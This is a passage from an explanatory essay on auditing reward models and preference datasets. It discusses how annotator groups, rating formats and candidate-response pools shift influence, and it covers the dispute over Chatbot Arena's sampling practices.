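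They also tried the method on the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels to be correct, so deleting everything the method flagged would also remove many correct labels.

The validation set determines which labels count as harmful. In this study it favoured concise answers, so an annotator who honestly prefers long ones would look like a source of errors. An auditor can instead build a separate validation set from each group's choices and check which labels work against that group. The sets can be small, since Min and colleagues got accurate results with 50 examples, but they have to resemble the training data. When the validation set came from HelpSteer2, the 80% figure fell to 62%. Min and colleagues also warn that the approximation may get worse in larger models.

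Other checks on label quality raise the same issue. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes scoring public preference datasets with an independent reward model, which often gave the rejected response the higher score. Some of the labels in these cases are probably mistakes, but others may come from people whose tastes the model's scores don't reflect.

### Testing on fresh pairs

An auditor should also test the finished reward model on contested pairs that were not used in training. The auditor needs a panel that represents the intended users, and enough judgements to tell what share of them prefers each response. If the model's errors favour the same group across many pairs, that group probably has more influence than its share of users would give it.

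This works even if the training data have no annotator identifiers. Some of the fresh pairs should come from a different source of candidates, because otherwise the test would have the same gaps as the training data. Errors on fresh pairs can also come from poor extrapolation, so the auditor needs the refits to link those errors to particular candidates.

Outsiders can run a version of this test without the training data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of whose opinions reward models favour, uses PRISM and 493 opinion survey questions from OpinionQA. Such tests can show that a reward model favours some people's opinions, but not whether this came from the candidate responses, the annotators or the underlying language model.

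Matching weights don't guarantee that every group gets a model it likes. In the first population described by Haghtalab and colleagues, both groups have exactly their headcount share on every pair. A Bradley–Terry fit still ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f, so 40% of people rank all of the top three in their bottom half. The researchers propose checking for local stability, which means that no more than 1/k of users prefer any one excluded model to all of the top k. Here 40% prefer f to all of the top three, above the limit of 33%. In tests based partly on Chatbot Arena data, they found that Bradley–Terry rankings can violate this condition.

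The developer should publish the comparison distribution, including the source of the candidates, the probability of each pair and any filters applied afterwards. Annotators' individual choices can reveal who they are, especially in a small group. If the groups are large enough, a table of each group's win rates for every pair would let outsiders recompute the weights without seeing individual records.

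### What happens when annotators or rating scales change

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of annotators affects the finished model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Participants of every background rated responses from the same collection of 1,761. The researchers then trained seven language models on the ratings of different groups, using equal numbers of ratings from each group.

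Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. GPT-4o mini did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Members of each group also disagreed a lot with each other, so these averages don't describe what every member wanted.

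The format of the ratings mattered too. Training on a five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The treatment of disagreement made a bigger difference:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating only | 0.146 |
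| Only responses on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That is plausible, but the methods also left different amounts of data. People disagreed on 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement removed most of the dataset. The amount of data can't explain all the differences in results, though, because averaging worked much better than taking the first person's rating, and both leave one rating per response.

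These results show that the choice of annotators and the handling of their ratings can change a model's behaviour. They don't show how candidate responses affect annotators' weights, because the researchers deliberately kept the responses the same. Testing that would require keeping the annotators the same and varying the pool of responses.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public example of how an operator's sampling decisions affect a Bradley–Terry fit. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one. The operator, LMArena (now called Arena), fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to rank the language models. The language models correspond to candidate responses, and the visitors to annotators.

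In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that the leaderboard favoured a few large companies. They acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They examined 2 million votes on 243 models. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. The operator had officially retired 47 models, but they found that 205 had almost stopped appearing. They also found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

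LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. It said any company could test private versions, and that choosing the best of 50 would add only about 11 points to a model's score after 3,000 votes, an advantage that would disappear as new votes arrived. It also said open models' share of the data was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The two figures seem to differ mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, or 38.6% together.

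LMArena then published more about its sampling. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, the ten highest-ranked models a weight of 3, and some others a weight of 1. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), an improved method introduced that July weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often that kind of comparison appears. This widened the margins of error. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments, and the operator states that scores "remain unbiased" however it sets those chances.

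That is true if one Bradley–Terry model describes all visitors. If visitors disagree, reweighting removes the effect of the sampling rates, but the result still depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a, b, e and f in the medical example are language models. The new ones, a and b, have a sampling weight of 5, and the old ones, e and f, have a weight of 1. Without reweighting, the visitors who like thorough answers have an effective weight of 52%, and a ranks first. Reweighting makes all four models count equally, which lowers that group's weight to 33% and puts b first. Which result is unbiased depends on how much e and f should count, and somebody has to decide that. Models that no longer appear on the leaderboard can also affect the result, because LMArena still counts votes that compare them with listed models.

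Reweighting pairs also doesn't correct for changes in who votes. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so Russian speakers had little say about models that disappeared early. In the paper's simulation of how this can matter, four models compete on two kinds of task, and the second kind becomes more common over time. One model beats another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. If the model that is better at the second kind is retired halfway through, the ranking of the others changes, because the retired model's results come almost entirely from the first kind.

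The simulation uses invented win rates, and Singh and colleagues studied fairness between models, not between groups of voters. Measuring how much influence each group has gained or lost would require votes linked to groups of visitors.

### Who publishes enough to audit

The leaderboard's operator publishes enough to run some of these tests. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the rankings, includes an example that fits a statistical model to a public dataset of about 140,000 votes. Anyone can use it to remove an AI model and see how the rankings of the others change. In 2025 the operator also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the names of the models, but the 2026 policy refers to releasing "a fraction of the data collected". Model names and votes are enough for the dropping test, but computing a group's effective weight also requires information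 about the voters.

PRISM is better suited to that because it links ratings to individual raters and their backgrounds, and names the model that wrote each response. Its main limitation for an audit is that most conversations are unique, so few people judged the same pair. Contested pairs are easier to find in the Community Alignment dataset, where many prompts have judgements from at least ten people.

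OpenAI and Meta have published general descriptions of where the candidate responses for InstructGPT and Llama 2 came from. An outsider can use these to guess which kinds of response might be missing, but would need the data itself to refit a reward model.

### Accidental and deliberate reweighting

An audit can show that a group's influence is out of proportion to its size, but it usually can't show whether anyone intended this. For example, someone who wanted the medium answer b to win could add the clumsy answers e and f after seeing the results of a pilot study. The dataset would be identical if they had added those answers only to teach the reward model that clumsy writing is bad.

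A consistent tilt across prompts doesn't prove intent, because a model with one strong habit will leave the same gap in the candidate responses every time. Better evidence would be records showing that the developer tried several pools and kept the one that favoured a particular group, or changed the sampling after seeing how each group had voted.

The public cases involve deliberate sampling decisions, but with stated aims other than changing annotators' weight. LMArena showed leading models more often to please visitors, and critics accused it of favouring certain companies. Nvidia filtered out disputed comparisons to improve data quality. Either decision could change how much some groups count without anyone planning it. The Community Alignment researchers, by contrast, openly aimed to include less commonly represented preferences.

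A developer can make later changes easier to detect by publishing the sampling rule before collecting any choices. Auditors could then compare the finished dataset with the rule and ask the developer to explain any difference.
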